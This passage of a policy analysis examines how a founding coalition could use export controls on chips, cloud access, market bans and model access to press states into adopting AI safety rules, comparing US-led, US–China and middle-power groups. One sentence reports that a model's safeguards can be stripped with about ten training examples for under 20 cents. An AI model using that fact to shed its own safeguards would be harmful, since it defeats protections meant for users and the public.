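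Neither group's rules are legally binding, and both groups decide by consensus. SIPRI (2022), a Stockholm institute that studies arms control, found that Russia's invasion of Ukraine, a fellow member of the missile group, had made consensus there even harder to reach. Lists of controlled items also leave gaps. In the early 1990s the nuclear suppliers learned that a country inside the Non-Proliferation Treaty had bought unlisted general-purpose equipment and used it to build listed items, so they began controlling such equipment too. Controls on AI chips could be evaded in a similar way, because a designer can make a chip that falls just below the limit.

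In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group made an exception to allow civilian nuclear trade with India, which had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections only at its civilian sites. An AI coalition could come under similar pressure to supply a large country that refused its standard.

The AI coalition would have an easier job than the nuclear suppliers in one respect. Belfield notes that each dual-use item on the nuclear suppliers' list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in making AI chips have between one and three.

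### Chips and the machines that make them

American export law covers most advanced chips even though factories in Taiwan make them. Under the *foreign direct product rule*, the United States claims control over goods made abroad with American technology or equipment. A company that sells such a chip to a restricted buyer without a licence can be prosecuted and lose access to American technology.

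Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, sells the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest features on leading chips, and the Dutch government has kept them out of China since 2019. Withholding machines takes effect more slowly than withholding chips, but the effect can last longer because it limits what a rival can make for itself. A coalition can also withhold the spare parts and engineers that buyers of older machines need from the manufacturer. Chinese chipmakers have got around the ban partly by using older machines to expose each layer of a chip several times, which is slower and wastes more chips. The ban is also expensive for ASML, which made more than a third of its 2024 sales in China even without selling its best machines there.

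#### From a worldwide rule to a rule about China

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes the rule's aim as supplying the best American chips and models to destinations willing to accept certain safety and security measures. No government has come closer to offering the conditional access that a founding group would need, although the conditions were mostly about preventing theft and resale.

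The rule never took full effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before most of its requirements were due to start, the Trump administration said it would not enforce them. Industry and American partners and allies had protested, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The allies' protests are a warning for the founders, who would hope to recruit those governments among the first.

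Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* reports that, on the same day, BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate American export controls and lead to prison sentences. A coalition can thus try to make its rival's product less attractive as well as withhold its own. The warning matters most to companies that also do business with the United States.

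The administration promised a replacement, but what followed was a series of narrower rules about China:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| January 2026 | BIS reviews exports of certain chips to China case by case, instead of presuming that it will refuse them |
| May 2026 | BIS confirms that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies also need licences |
| November 2026 | New licences for data centres that rent large amounts of computing to Chinese companies, and for chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand |

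The January change, in BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), came with conditions: buyers have to screen their customers, an independent laboratory has to check every shipment, and BIS asks exporters for a list of remote users in China and seven other places. The May guidance, summarised in the law firm Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), cleared up confusion caused by the withdrawal of the worldwide rule. In November, BIS finally repealed most of that rule.

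These controls give other governments almost no reason to regulate AI. Whether a company needs a licence depends mainly on where it or its parent has its headquarters. A Chinese developer could follow the world's strictest safety rules and still need one. Brazil has more binding rules on general-purpose AI than most of the countries Schwab and colleagues studied, yet it is now on the list of countries that need licences because BIS fears they will pass chips on. American-owned companies there are exempt. To make access conditional on regulation, the United States would have to take a state off the list once it passed and enforced AI laws.

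Chip controls also expose the founders to retaliation. In September 2025, BIS extended its restrictions to affiliates of companies on its blacklists. In October, China announced export limits on rare earths and permanent magnets, which many industries need. Both sides suspended these measures after Presidents Trump and Xi met, according to Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* (2025). The United States gave up the affiliate restrictions for a year to protect its supplies.

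#### How many chips get through?

Smuggled and rented chips "probably make up almost half of China's AI compute", according to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026). One Singaporean company, Megaspeed, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips and rented many of them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, which was generally legal. When Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025, it could not find about 50,000 of the chips. Megaspeed denies smuggling, and Nvidia later said it had located substantially all of them. In another case, a Bangkok firm reportedly received servers that would need over 100 megawatts of data centre capacity, while Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts in total.

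Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips entered mainland China legally in the eleven months after the United States allowed their sale.

Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, put the total at more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips, enough power for roughly a million H100s. They work for SemiAnalysis, which sells data on the chip market, and they draw partly on public trade statistics. The value of servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports exporting to China, because China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records only their first destination. The gap shows that many Taiwanese servers reach China through other countries, but not that all of them are illegal, since the figures include ordinary servers. Prices are stronger evidence, because servers from Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to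 $450,000 each, far more than an ordinary server costs.

Both estimates rely partly on private data, and smuggling is poorly documented, but they agree that the leaks are large. They also suggest that China still relies heavily on American chips obtained through those leaks. China's own production is tiny compared with Nvidia's. If the founders could close the leaks, Chinese companies would struggle to replace the lost chips for several years. They would also have a strong reason to fund a domestic industry that would make them less vulnerable to the next embargo.

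### Cloud computing

A company can use an advanced chip without possessing it by renting time in a data centre abroad. Most countries usually get AI computing this way. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites research by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins which found that only 30 countries had public cloud regions with the necessary chips. The United States and China together had almost as many of these regions as the rest of the world combined.

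Cloud access is easier to take back than chips. A member state that certifies Norland and later regrets it can't recall the chips in Norland's data centre, but it can order its cloud companies to close Norland's accounts the same day. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Governing Through the Cloud* that cloud companies can probably use billing records and basic technical data to tell a large training run from ordinary use, and to measure how much compute it takes. The companies can't see what data a customer trains on, or whether it has run a particular safety test, without access to the customer's code and data.

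A customer can hide behind a shell company or divide a training run among several providers. It can also move to a country with looser rules, which is why Heim and colleagues say their scheme depends on many governments adopting it.

The United States mostly let Chinese companies rent advanced chips abroad until late 2026. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that BIS began mapping how they rented Nvidia chips after the Chinese model Kimi K3 drew attention to the practice. The rule that followed in November is meant to align controls on remote access with those on shipping chips (BIS, 2026). It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo.

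The rule sets the limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation:

H100 score ≈ 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

The limit is therefore about 760 H100s. Norland's data centre, which has 5,000 advanced chips, would cross it by renting out less than a sixth of them to Chinese customers. Linked data centres count as one, so the operator could not avoid the limit by splitting the chips between two connected buildings. The limit also covers a data centre that takes on Chinese customers after the chips arrive. Centres that already serve such customers must get a licence by mid-February 2027 or risk losing future supplies.

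The restrictions quickly hurt countries that a founding group would want as members. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that banks paused loans for data centres there. They also point out that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

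### Selling AI products in members' markets

Access to customers is the one benefit the United States does not dominate. The EU, Japan, India and other large economies could each refuse to admit AI products from uncertified states. This costs members less than refusing to sell chips because, although their consumers lose some choice and pay higher prices, their own developers gain customers.

Such a ban would be hard to enforce because software doesn't have to pass through a port, where a customs officer can open a container of refrigerators and look for banned coolant. A model can be downloaded, run on a foreign server that returns only its outputs, or built into a car as one component among hundreds. Inspecting the file would not help much, since a model's weights are billions of numbers with no mark of origin. A company could take a model from an uncertified state, train it a little further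 and sell it under a new name.

Governments would have to work through businesses they can reach. They could make app stores and cloud companies remove uncertified services, require suppliers to public hospitals and schools to document their models, and hold importers liable for false declarations. This would probably keep uncertified AI out of most large companies, which have lawyers and want to protect their reputations. It would do little to stop individuals and small firms from downloading a free model. Members would also have to decide what to do about their own companies that had already built products on Chinese open-weight models.

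#### Would a ban survive in trade law?

Trager and colleagues expect their trade restrictions to survive a legal challenge, and they acknowledge a debate about whether world trade law covers AI at all. If it does, goods and services fall under different agreements. A tractor with AI guidance is a good, while paid access to a model over the internet is probably a service. Both agreements generally forbid treating one member country worse than another, with exceptions for safety and security.

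The closest precedent is a United States ban on shrimp from countries that it had not certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets. Four Asian countries complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose Appellate Body ruled in 1998 that the ban's goal was acceptable but that the United States had applied it unfairly. The United States had required other countries to adopt essentially the same programme as its own, negotiated seriously with only some of them, and rejected shrimp caught by turtle-safe methods if they came from an uncertified country. It then agreed to accept programmes that were comparably effective and tried to negotiate with the remaining countries. The Appellate Body upheld the revised ban in 2001.

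This precedent is encouraging for the founders because it let a large market make access depend on another state's laws. It also shows a weakness in certifying only states. Norland's tractor maker, whose small guidance model threatens nobody, is in the same position as the careful shrimp boat. A WTO panel might ask why the members could not test the tractor. An exception for products that a foreign company can prove safe would make the ban easier to defend, but fewer companies would then press their governments to seek certification.

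Weak enforcement would undermine both the ban and the legal case for it. If anyone can download the banned models, the ban may contribute too little to safety to justify blocking trade.

Two other rulings suggest how to design the agreement. In 2005 the United States failed to fully justify its ban on foreign online gambling, because it could not show that it applied the same ban to domestic betting on horse races. Founders that bound foreign developers by law but accepted voluntary promises from their own developers would have the same problem. In 2012 the Appellate Body refused to treat a dolphin protection agreement as an international standard, because new countries could join only by invitation. Trager and colleagues rely on an international standard to justify the restrictions, so a founding group that admitted members only by invitation could lose that argument. To avoid this, certification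 would have to be open to any state that met the criteria.

The WTO's security exception is broader. Under certain conditions, it lets a state take "any action which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. It can justify a ban on exporting advanced chips more easily than a ban on importing tractors. WTO panels have held since 2019 that they can review such claims, and in December 2022 they rejected an American security defence of tariffs on steel. China filed a complaint about American chip controls the same month.

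A government that loses a WTO dispute may be able to avoid the consequences. The Appellate Body stopped functioning in December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new judges, so a losing country can block a ruling by appealing to a body that cannot hear the case. The EU and some other members have agreed on a substitute appeals process for disputes among themselves. Trade law would therefore restrain the EU's part of a ban more than the American part.

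### The strongest models

American developers control access to most of the leading models because they keep them on their own servers. Excluding a country is technically simple, since developers can refuse to serve its customers. Those customers can get around the ban by disguising their location or buying through a reseller. Competitors can also train their own models on a leading model's answers, and thieves can copy its weights. Exclusion also reduces the developers' revenue and gives the excluded customers a reason to build their systems around someone else's model.

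The US government no longer has a specific control on exporting the weights of advanced AI models. Its worldwide rule of January 2025 included one for certain models, but BIS removed that control in November 2026. Access now depends mostly on what each company decides.

#### The free alternative

Outsiders can download a model that is nearly as good as the best closed ones. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models. In October, Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. Once people have copied a model's weights, no coalition can take them back. A free model improves what every state can get without joining, which makes the joining condition harder to meet.

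Outsiders can also get open-weight models from American companies. By Raschka's calculation, the best of these, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. If Chinese developers stopped publishing their weights tomorrow, outsiders would be set back only about three months. To withhold models effectively, the founders would also have to stop their own companies from giving them away, and companies that compete by giving models away would object.

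Running the largest open-weight models takes many chips, even though the weights are free. Countries without those chips can run smaller versions on ordinary servers, as Gomes notes, but these are less capable. Withholding chips can therefore limit what outsiders can do with free models. Chinese developers also use rented Nvidia chips, so ending those rentals could slow the development of the next open-weight models. The November rule is too recent to have shown such an effect.

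Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restrictions without a supervised alternative can make AI less safe. Users who lose access to a monitored service turn to unmonitored models, and removing a model's safeguards can take as few as ten training examples and less than 20 cents. The evidence that restrictions have caused such a shift is mostly circumstantial, since people would download free models anyway. But the argument still supports offering cheap, supervised cloud access to states like Norland while they work towards certification, which would keep more of their users on monitored services than a complete ban would.

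#### What falling costs do to the threat

Even a state with few chips can eventually afford what the leaders have now. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Work that costs $1 million today would cost about $77,000 in a year and $5,900 in two. If exclusion reduces the amount of computing a state can afford, the resulting delay is roughly

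delay in years = log(computing with access ÷ computing without it) ÷ log(13)

A state left with a tenth of the computing could do today's work about 11 months later, and one left with a hundredth could do it about 22 months later. Even severe exclusion would therefore delay a particular use of AI by only a year or two if the resources it required kept falling at this rate. The delay might be longer, because some of that fall comes from better chips, which the excluded state could not buy.

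The calculation applies to using models, not training them. Gomes points out that the largest savings have come from running trained models, while training at the frontier still needs a concentration of computing that few countries have. The leaders also keep improving their models, so a state can remain a year behind indefinitely. How much that matters depends on what the state wants AI for. A hospital can summarise medical records with last year's model, but that model is not enough for a developer trying to build the world's best or an agency defending a power grid against attackers who have this year's. The founders are therefore losing leverage fastest over ordinary users and keeping it longest over states with frontier ambitions, whose developers the standard most needs to cover.

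#### Models for approved users only

Developers have begun to reserve some of their most dangerous capabilities for approved users. In November 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model in two versions, according to its announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

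A security team with access to an approved model can look for weaknesses in its country's software before attackers can do so with an open-weight model, an advantage that comparisons of public models do not capture. Epoch AI estimates this head start at six to seven months. It would become more valuable as models got better at finding flaws, as long as the gap did not close.

The benefit is only partly a club good, because when a member's team finds a flaw in a widely used operating system, the repair protects outsiders too. Members do get an exclusive head start on software that only one country uses, such as the control system of its electricity grid. Founders could offer each new member help securing those systems, and an outsider could not easily get that help from a free model of the same quality.

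Sharing a tool that finds flaws would be dangerous, however, because attackers can use it as well as defenders, and a government could use it against other members. The missile suppliers faced a similar problem and agreed that membership gives no right to buy another member's technology. If AI founders kept the same freedom to refuse, a state like Norland could not count on getting access. It would be safer for the developer to keep the model on its own servers, let Norland's approved security team use it under supervision, and end the access if Norland lost its certificate.

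## Which states would have to be in the founding group?

No single government has everything a founding group would need. The United States has most of the chips and the leading developers, China has the developers closest behind them, and the EU has the most detailed law. Proposals differ mainly in which of these governments they would leave out at the start. One would gather democracies around the United States and exclude China. Another would begin with an agreement between the United States and China. A third would have middle powers go first and let the superpowers join later.

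The choice of founders affects how much outsiders would gain by joining. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the United States holds half of the world's AI economy, China a fifth, and the middle powers together another fifth. Suppose also that full access is worth 6 to an outside state, and that members may trade only with one another, as under the automatic clause Trager and colleagues proposed. A state that joins gains access to the members but loses access to the large economies outside.

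| Founders | Access gained | Access given up | Gain before compliance costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and middle powers | 6 × 0.7 = 4.2 | China, 6 × 0.2 = 1.2 | 3.0 |
| United States and China | 6 × 0.7 = 4.2 | Middle powers, 6 × 0.2 = 1.2 | 3.0 |
| Middle powers | 6 × 0.2 = 1.2 | United States and China, 6 × 0.7 = 4.2 | −3.0 |

The top two groups start out equal, but the US–China group has better prospects. Most middle powers depend on American chips and on American or Chinese models, so they would probably follow. Outsiders would then have no large alternative, and joining would be worth 5.4 to each of them. China is much harder to win over because it has its own models and a small chip industry. A group of democracies might therefore face a rival supplier for as long as the group lasted.

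A group of middle powers that applied the automatic clause would cut its members off from most of the AI economy, so it would have to attract members in some other way.

### Democracies led by the United States

Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued for a group of democracies in a June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026), an article for the Toda Peace Institute, describes the plan. Independent assessors would test frontier models above a compute threshold, and governments could block or withdraw any that posed an unacceptable risk in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, or automated research that could speed up the other three. Democracies would coordinate these rules, share chips and chipmaking technology with trusted partners, and restrict adversaries' access. Amodei treats universal participation as a long-term aspiration.

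The three company heads at the G7 summit in Évian did not all ask for the same thing. Amodei wanted a coalition that would also cooperate on cyberattacks, bioterrorism and intelligence, and PYMNTS compares the idea to a NATO for AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI called for an international forum to set "globally accepted standards for testing". That sounds closer to a body open to everyone. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly agreed that the United States could take a leading role.

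A group of democracies could probably start sooner than one that included China. Its members would mostly be allies that already share intelligence, and they could exchange details of a dangerous capability without giving those details to a rival. They would also lose little legal trade by leaving China out, since American export controls already keep most of the best chips out of the country.

A group of friendly states can also bring in its rivals later. Eight governments, led by the United States, drafted the first statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1954 and 1955. The Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, India and Brazil then joined the negotiations, and a conference of 81 states approved the final text in 1956. The IAEA is a good precedent for starting small, but a weaker one for Amodei's plan, because the Soviet Union joined the negotiations while it could still change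 the text.

China's absence would matter more for some rules than for others. If democracies required outside testing and incident reports, their own developers would be safer whatever China did. But a limit on how capable models may become would not delay a dangerous capability for long if it bound only democracies, because Chinese developers are only months behind.

Excluding China because it is not a democracy would also remove its reason to regulate its developers to the founders' satisfaction, since it could never qualify. Supporters of exclusion might answer that China is unlikely to comply anyway, and that the group should aim at the many states between the two superpowers. That is reasonable for product rules, but it leaves China's frontier developers, the second-largest group, outside the agreement.

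#### Doubts about the leader

Days before the Évian summit, the US Commerce Department cited national security and ordered Anthropic to shut down its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which cut off every foreign user, according to The Next Web (2026). A later version of Fable was generally available by November, but the order had already strengthened fears in Europe and Canada of an American "kill switch". The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* notes that Washington's willingness to act alone could undermine the coalition the companies wanted.

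The order matters for the joining condition because access is the main thing the founders would offer. If a government thinks there is a one-in-four chance that Washington will cut it off even if it follows the rules, access worth 4 is worth only 3 to it. A US-led group could reduce this doubt by letting members cut off a certified state only after an independent finding that it had broken the rules. The United States would then have to give up some of the freedom it used in June.

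#### Ryan's critique

Ryan accepts Amodei's domestic proposals but objects to the international ones. A biological weapon designed with AI would threaten people whether or not their government belonged to the coalition. Ryan argues that a closed group would lack two things any serious scheme needs: knowledge of what is happening in the countries where much of the risk lies, and input on the rules from the countries it expects to comply. Ryan wants a United Nations process on verification and a body with authority beyond any one coalition to certify the most dangerous systems.

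Ryan also raises a counter-argument that Amodei did not: verification has always been difficult for biological and cyber dangers. Governments spent a decade negotiating inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention, but in 2001 the United States rejected the draft and left the negotiations. Ryan concludes that work on verification should begin early. The same history can also support Amodei, because one powerful government could end negotiations that were open to all members.

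Ryan's main precedent is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which grew to about 190 member states. The United States and the Soviet Union wrote the core of the treaty between them and presented identical drafts to a disarmament conference in 1967. Other governments then won changes, including promises of access to peaceful nuclear technology and of negotiations on disarmament. The treaty therefore shows that rivals can found a broad agreement, but not that many states have to take part in the drafting from the start.

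### The United States and China together

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that considers advanced AI a threat to human survival, has drafted an agreement along these lines. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans at every mental task, until researchers had learned to control it. Scher and colleagues think the halt could last decades.

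MIRI's draft agreement would prohibit training runs above about 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. It would ban the model that Norland plans to train, whereas Trager and colleagues would require only a licence for it. The coalition would also restrict research into better training methods, because otherwise developers could keep building more capable models within the limit.

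The two superpowers would be the first members of an Executive Council that governs the agreement. They could add states with significant power or control over some part of AI development. Scher and colleagues want to keep the council small so that the agreement can change quickly. Other countries could join the coalition without joining the council.

The case for starting with the United States and China rests on how soon others could catch up. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years. A joint pause could therefore last much longer before others caught up, but a halt of decades would still require more states to join the agreement.

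Scher and colleagues expect most countries to join once they understand the danger. The coalition would offer security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. States that refused could face export controls, sanctions and visa bans, and the coalition might go further and disrupt a project that came close to superintelligence. Scher and colleagues say the influence of the United States and China would "likely be sufficient" for this. That is plausible, since the two countries hold most of the world's AI compute, but it is an untested judgement about power politics.

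#### What the two governments have done so far

The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in November 2023. Their officials held a first round of talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, where the Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. The two countries also supported each other's resolutions on AI at the United Nations that year, before Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

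Contacts have continued under President Trump. In September 2026 the two governments agreed on a channel for AI incidents, and in November they met in Shenzhen. They have not agreed on a minimum standard for developers.

An incident channel can be useful without a minimum regulatory standard. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company's systems, the US government could explain that it was an accident before China treated it as an attack. But such a channel is used after something has gone wrong, and it does not require any company to test its models.

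The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line between their capitals in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. Less than two months later, they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. More than a hundred states signed within months. The crisis had given both governments reasons to want the line and the treaty, so the line did not cause the treaty. But the sequence shows that rivals can move quickly from communicating to limiting their weapons programs, and that many other states may then follow.

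The same case shows how far such an agreement can fall short. The superpowers continued testing underground, which let them keep improving their weapons. France and China, the two states with the strongest reasons to test, refused to sign, and China kept testing in the atmosphere until 1980. A US–China agreement on AI could likewise attract most countries but not the one that was about to catch up.

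#### Would two superpowers set a strict standard?

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not exist. Their draft depends on both governments becoming very worried about superintelligence, and on each believing the other had stopped. They suggest approaching the full agreement in stages. A narrower deal seems more likely in the near term, perhaps one to keep dangerous biological capabilities away from terrorists, since neither government would gain from letting them spread.

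Even if the United States and China agreed, their companies might prefer a weak standard. TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* argues that both countries benefit from weak outside limits, which preserve their dominance of the market. A council of only these two would have no member to press for a stricter standard, and the EU would have to accept whatever they could tolerate.

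Strict rules could create a different grievance. The MIRI draft would ban new training above 10²⁴ FLOP but let people keep using existing models. American and Chinese companies have already trained many models far above that limit and would keep them, while no one in India, Brazil or Norland could legally train an equal. States without nuclear weapons have made a similar complaint about the Non-Proliferation Treaty for decades, though nearly all of them have stayed in it. But AI, unlike nuclear weapons, is useful in hospitals and factories, so accepting a permanent disadvantage in it could harm a state much more.

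An agreement led by the United States and China would need to cover Taiwan's chip factories but could not offer Taiwan a normal seat, because China considers Taiwan part of its territory and opposes its membership of most international organizations. The World Trade Organization got around this in 2002 by admitting Taiwan as a "separate customs territory".

### Middle powers first

If the superpowers will not agree with each other, and many allies do not trust the United States, other governments might start an agreement without them. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* argued in October 2026 that middle powers increasingly see the need to cooperate and that Britain should help them do it. Reuters had already reported in April that Britain would work with France, Germany and Canada on AI security, after its AI Security Institute found in tests that Anthropic's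 Mythos model could exploit security weaknesses.

Middle powers can contribute testing even if they have no frontier developer of their own. Many governments have to decide whether hospitals and banks may use a new model, and few have the staff to examine it. If ten of them relied on one trusted institute, each would save money and the developer would face one set of tests instead of ten. The institute would still need access to the models, which for now comes through agreements with the companies.

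A more ambitious proposal is a treaty under which middle powers would deter both superpowers from dangerous AI development. This is more plausible than it first sounds, because middle powers control several things that neither superpower can quickly replace, such as Dutch lithography machines. South Korean companies make most of the fast memory that AI chips need, and Japanese companies supply essential chipmaking materials. The EU, Japan, India and Britain also have many of the customers for AI.

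The threat to withhold chips would be powerful if the superpowers believed it. If a country's computing capacity grew at the worldwide rate of 3.3-fold a year, a year without new chips would leave it with about 30 percent of the capacity it had planned.

Suppose a superpower would lose 20 units by accepting a limit on training and 50 under an embargo. It would accept the limit only if it thought the chance of an embargo was above 40 percent if it refused. The United States would have good reasons to think the chance is lower. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on American military protection, and ASML's machines contain American parts. The G7 has already given way to American pressure over the global minimum tax. Middle powers could threaten China more credibly, but a treaty that deterred only China would in effect be a US-led coalition.

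The superpowers could also split the group by offering its members separate deals. Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure the supply of minerals, chips and models, has 24 signatories, including Japan, South Korea and the EU. France opposed EU participation at first, but the EU joined in late June 2026. Brookings concludes that middle powers without a framework of their own still side with Washington by default, despite growing distrust of it. Supporters of a middle-power group can read this as a reason to build one, but it also suggests that building one would be hard.

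Middle powers may increase their leverage over time. Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) treats industrial policy as central to shaping the AI supply chain. Its example is Vietnam, which wants to raise its share of the world's chip assembly, packaging and testing from 1 to 8 percent in ten years. Larger shares of such steps would help, but ten years is a long time for a plan meant to influence the next few generations of models.

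Another objection is that many of these governments have little AI regulation of their own. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *Will Canada govern AI for the public good* criticises Canada for presenting itself as the anchor of a middle-power alternative when it has no functioning AI law. Britain has no general AI law either. Of the likely founders, only the EU and South Korea impose binding duties on the developers of the most capable models.

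A middle-power group would do best with rules it can enforce by controlling access to its markets. If the EU, Britain, Japan and Canada all required the same safety test for sale, American developers would probably comply, because those customers are worth far more than the cost of a test. The group would only have to refuse individual products that failed, not cut off trade with either superpower. But it could not enforce the test on military projects or on models that companies used only internally, where the most dangerous capabilities may appear first.

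### Britain's attempt at the G20

Britain's presidency of the G20, which begins later in December 2026, will test how far a middle power can get toward an AI agreement. The G20 includes the United States, China, the EU and most other large economies. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use the year to agree the Manchester Compact on human oversight and safety. According to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Burnham*, he told the United Nations in September that Britain was America's closest ally, had deep ties with the EU, and worked with China, India and Brazil.

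The plan combines two strategies that may conflict. Burnham presents Britain as an "honest broker" between the superpowers, which suggests a text that both can sign. But Chatham House's *What the Burnham government should do in its foreign policy* (2026) recommends that Britain pursue "coalitions of the willing", including during its G20 year, and these could go ahead without a superpower that refused to join. If Britain signalled that it was ready to proceed with a smaller group, a superpower might negotiate more seriously to avoid being left out, or it might stop treating Britain as neutral.

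#### The Gordon Brown model

Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a POLITICO report from early December, says Burnham hopes to repeat what Gordon Brown did as the last British leader to chair the G20. In April 2009, Brown brought leaders together in London to strengthen financial regulation. They created the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates much of the world's financial regulation though it cannot enforce its standards.

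A financial crisis helped Brown. Banks had collapsed, every participating government was losing money, and none could end the crisis alone. Chatham House (2026) argued that rapid progress on AI governance might also have to wait for a crisis, noting that the Chernobyl disaster had led to agreement on nuclear safety norms. Just five months after that accident, governments adopted a convention requiring states to warn one another of nuclear accidents that could cross borders.

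The AI incidents of 2026 have not had a comparable effect. Governments responded with voluntary texts and requests for information, and few people outside the industry lost anything. A founding group that waits for a larger accident may agree much more easily, but some accidents could be too severe to learn from. Britain could prepare for a less severe one by drafting an agreement in advance, since Brown's summit left little time to design institutions.

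#### What Washington wants

The US government used its G20 presidency to argue against what Britain is attempting. At a meeting in North Carolina on 1 September, it pressed members to avoid new rules for AI, according to Insurance Journal's *US Urges Hands-Off Approach to AI Regulation at G20 Tech Meeting* (2026). It also asked them not to create new international bodies. The Next Web's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (2026) sets out a fair case for that position, which is that bodies founded now would be designed around a technology nobody understands well and would be slow to correct if the design proved wrong.

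A less principled reason is that a country with most of the leading developers has less to gain from international oversight than countries with none. Trump called such oversight a "globalist scheme" at the United Nations on 22 September, hours before Burnham spoke there (Federalna, *Burnham pozvao na globalne standarde za regulisanje vještačke inteligencije*, 2026).

The American position is not entirely fixed. Curi (2026), in *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop*, describes an administration that wants the world to follow its lead but is divided at home. Trump signed the White House Accord a week after rejecting international oversight. Washington may therefore accept common standards more readily if they look like American ones that others have adopted. Britain could also avoid the objection to new bodies by working through existing ones, such as the network of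 national AI security institutes.

The G20's September statement stressed national sovereignty and pointed governments to their existing rules for each sector. All members supported it, including the United States and China. Henna Virkkunen of the European Commission said afterwards that "it's not easy to agree among so many different countries", according to TechRepublic.

POLITICO reported in December that insiders expect other governments to follow once Washington and Beijing agree. The September statement is consistent with this. The two superpowers agreed and everyone else signed, but the text opposed new regulators, which is not the result Britain would hope for. Other states may follow the superpowers towards weak rules as readily as towards strict ones.

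#### Can Britain go ahead without them?

Krasodomski (2026) argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that Britain can lead on limits to prevent a loss of control over AI, but needs the support of the United States and China. The G20 decides by consensus, so either country could block a common text.

One exception is the declaration that the G20 adopted in South Africa in November 2025 without American support. The Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance* interprets this as a sign that other states have become less willing to wait for everyone. However, the United States had boycotted that summit, which made it easier for the rest to proceed. Britain would find it much harder to override an American delegation that attended, and has more to lose from trying.

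Britain would have partners for a smaller agreement. On 21 September, Norway and Finland launched a call for international control of AI, and more than 20 countries joined it, including Germany, Canada and Ireland. Nine governments, including Britain's, have signed the Paris Call. Neither group has yet made access to chips or markets conditional on following its principles, so an outsider loses nothing by ignoring them.

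Britain's bargaining position is modest. Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that industrial electricity costs three times as much in Britain as in the United States, and that nobody knows on what terms Britain will have access to the most advanced AI. The government also has to settle its own policy. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reports that ministers were struggling in October to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover. Parliament is pressing for stronger oversight at home, as Business Quarter reports, but the government wants the international agreement first.

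That order weakens Britain as a founder, because Britain would be asking other governments to require something its own law does not. A short British law on testing and incident reports would cause little diplomatic friction, since the companies have already accepted similar duties elsewhere, and it would give other governments a text to copy.

### Could a small group block a wider agreement?

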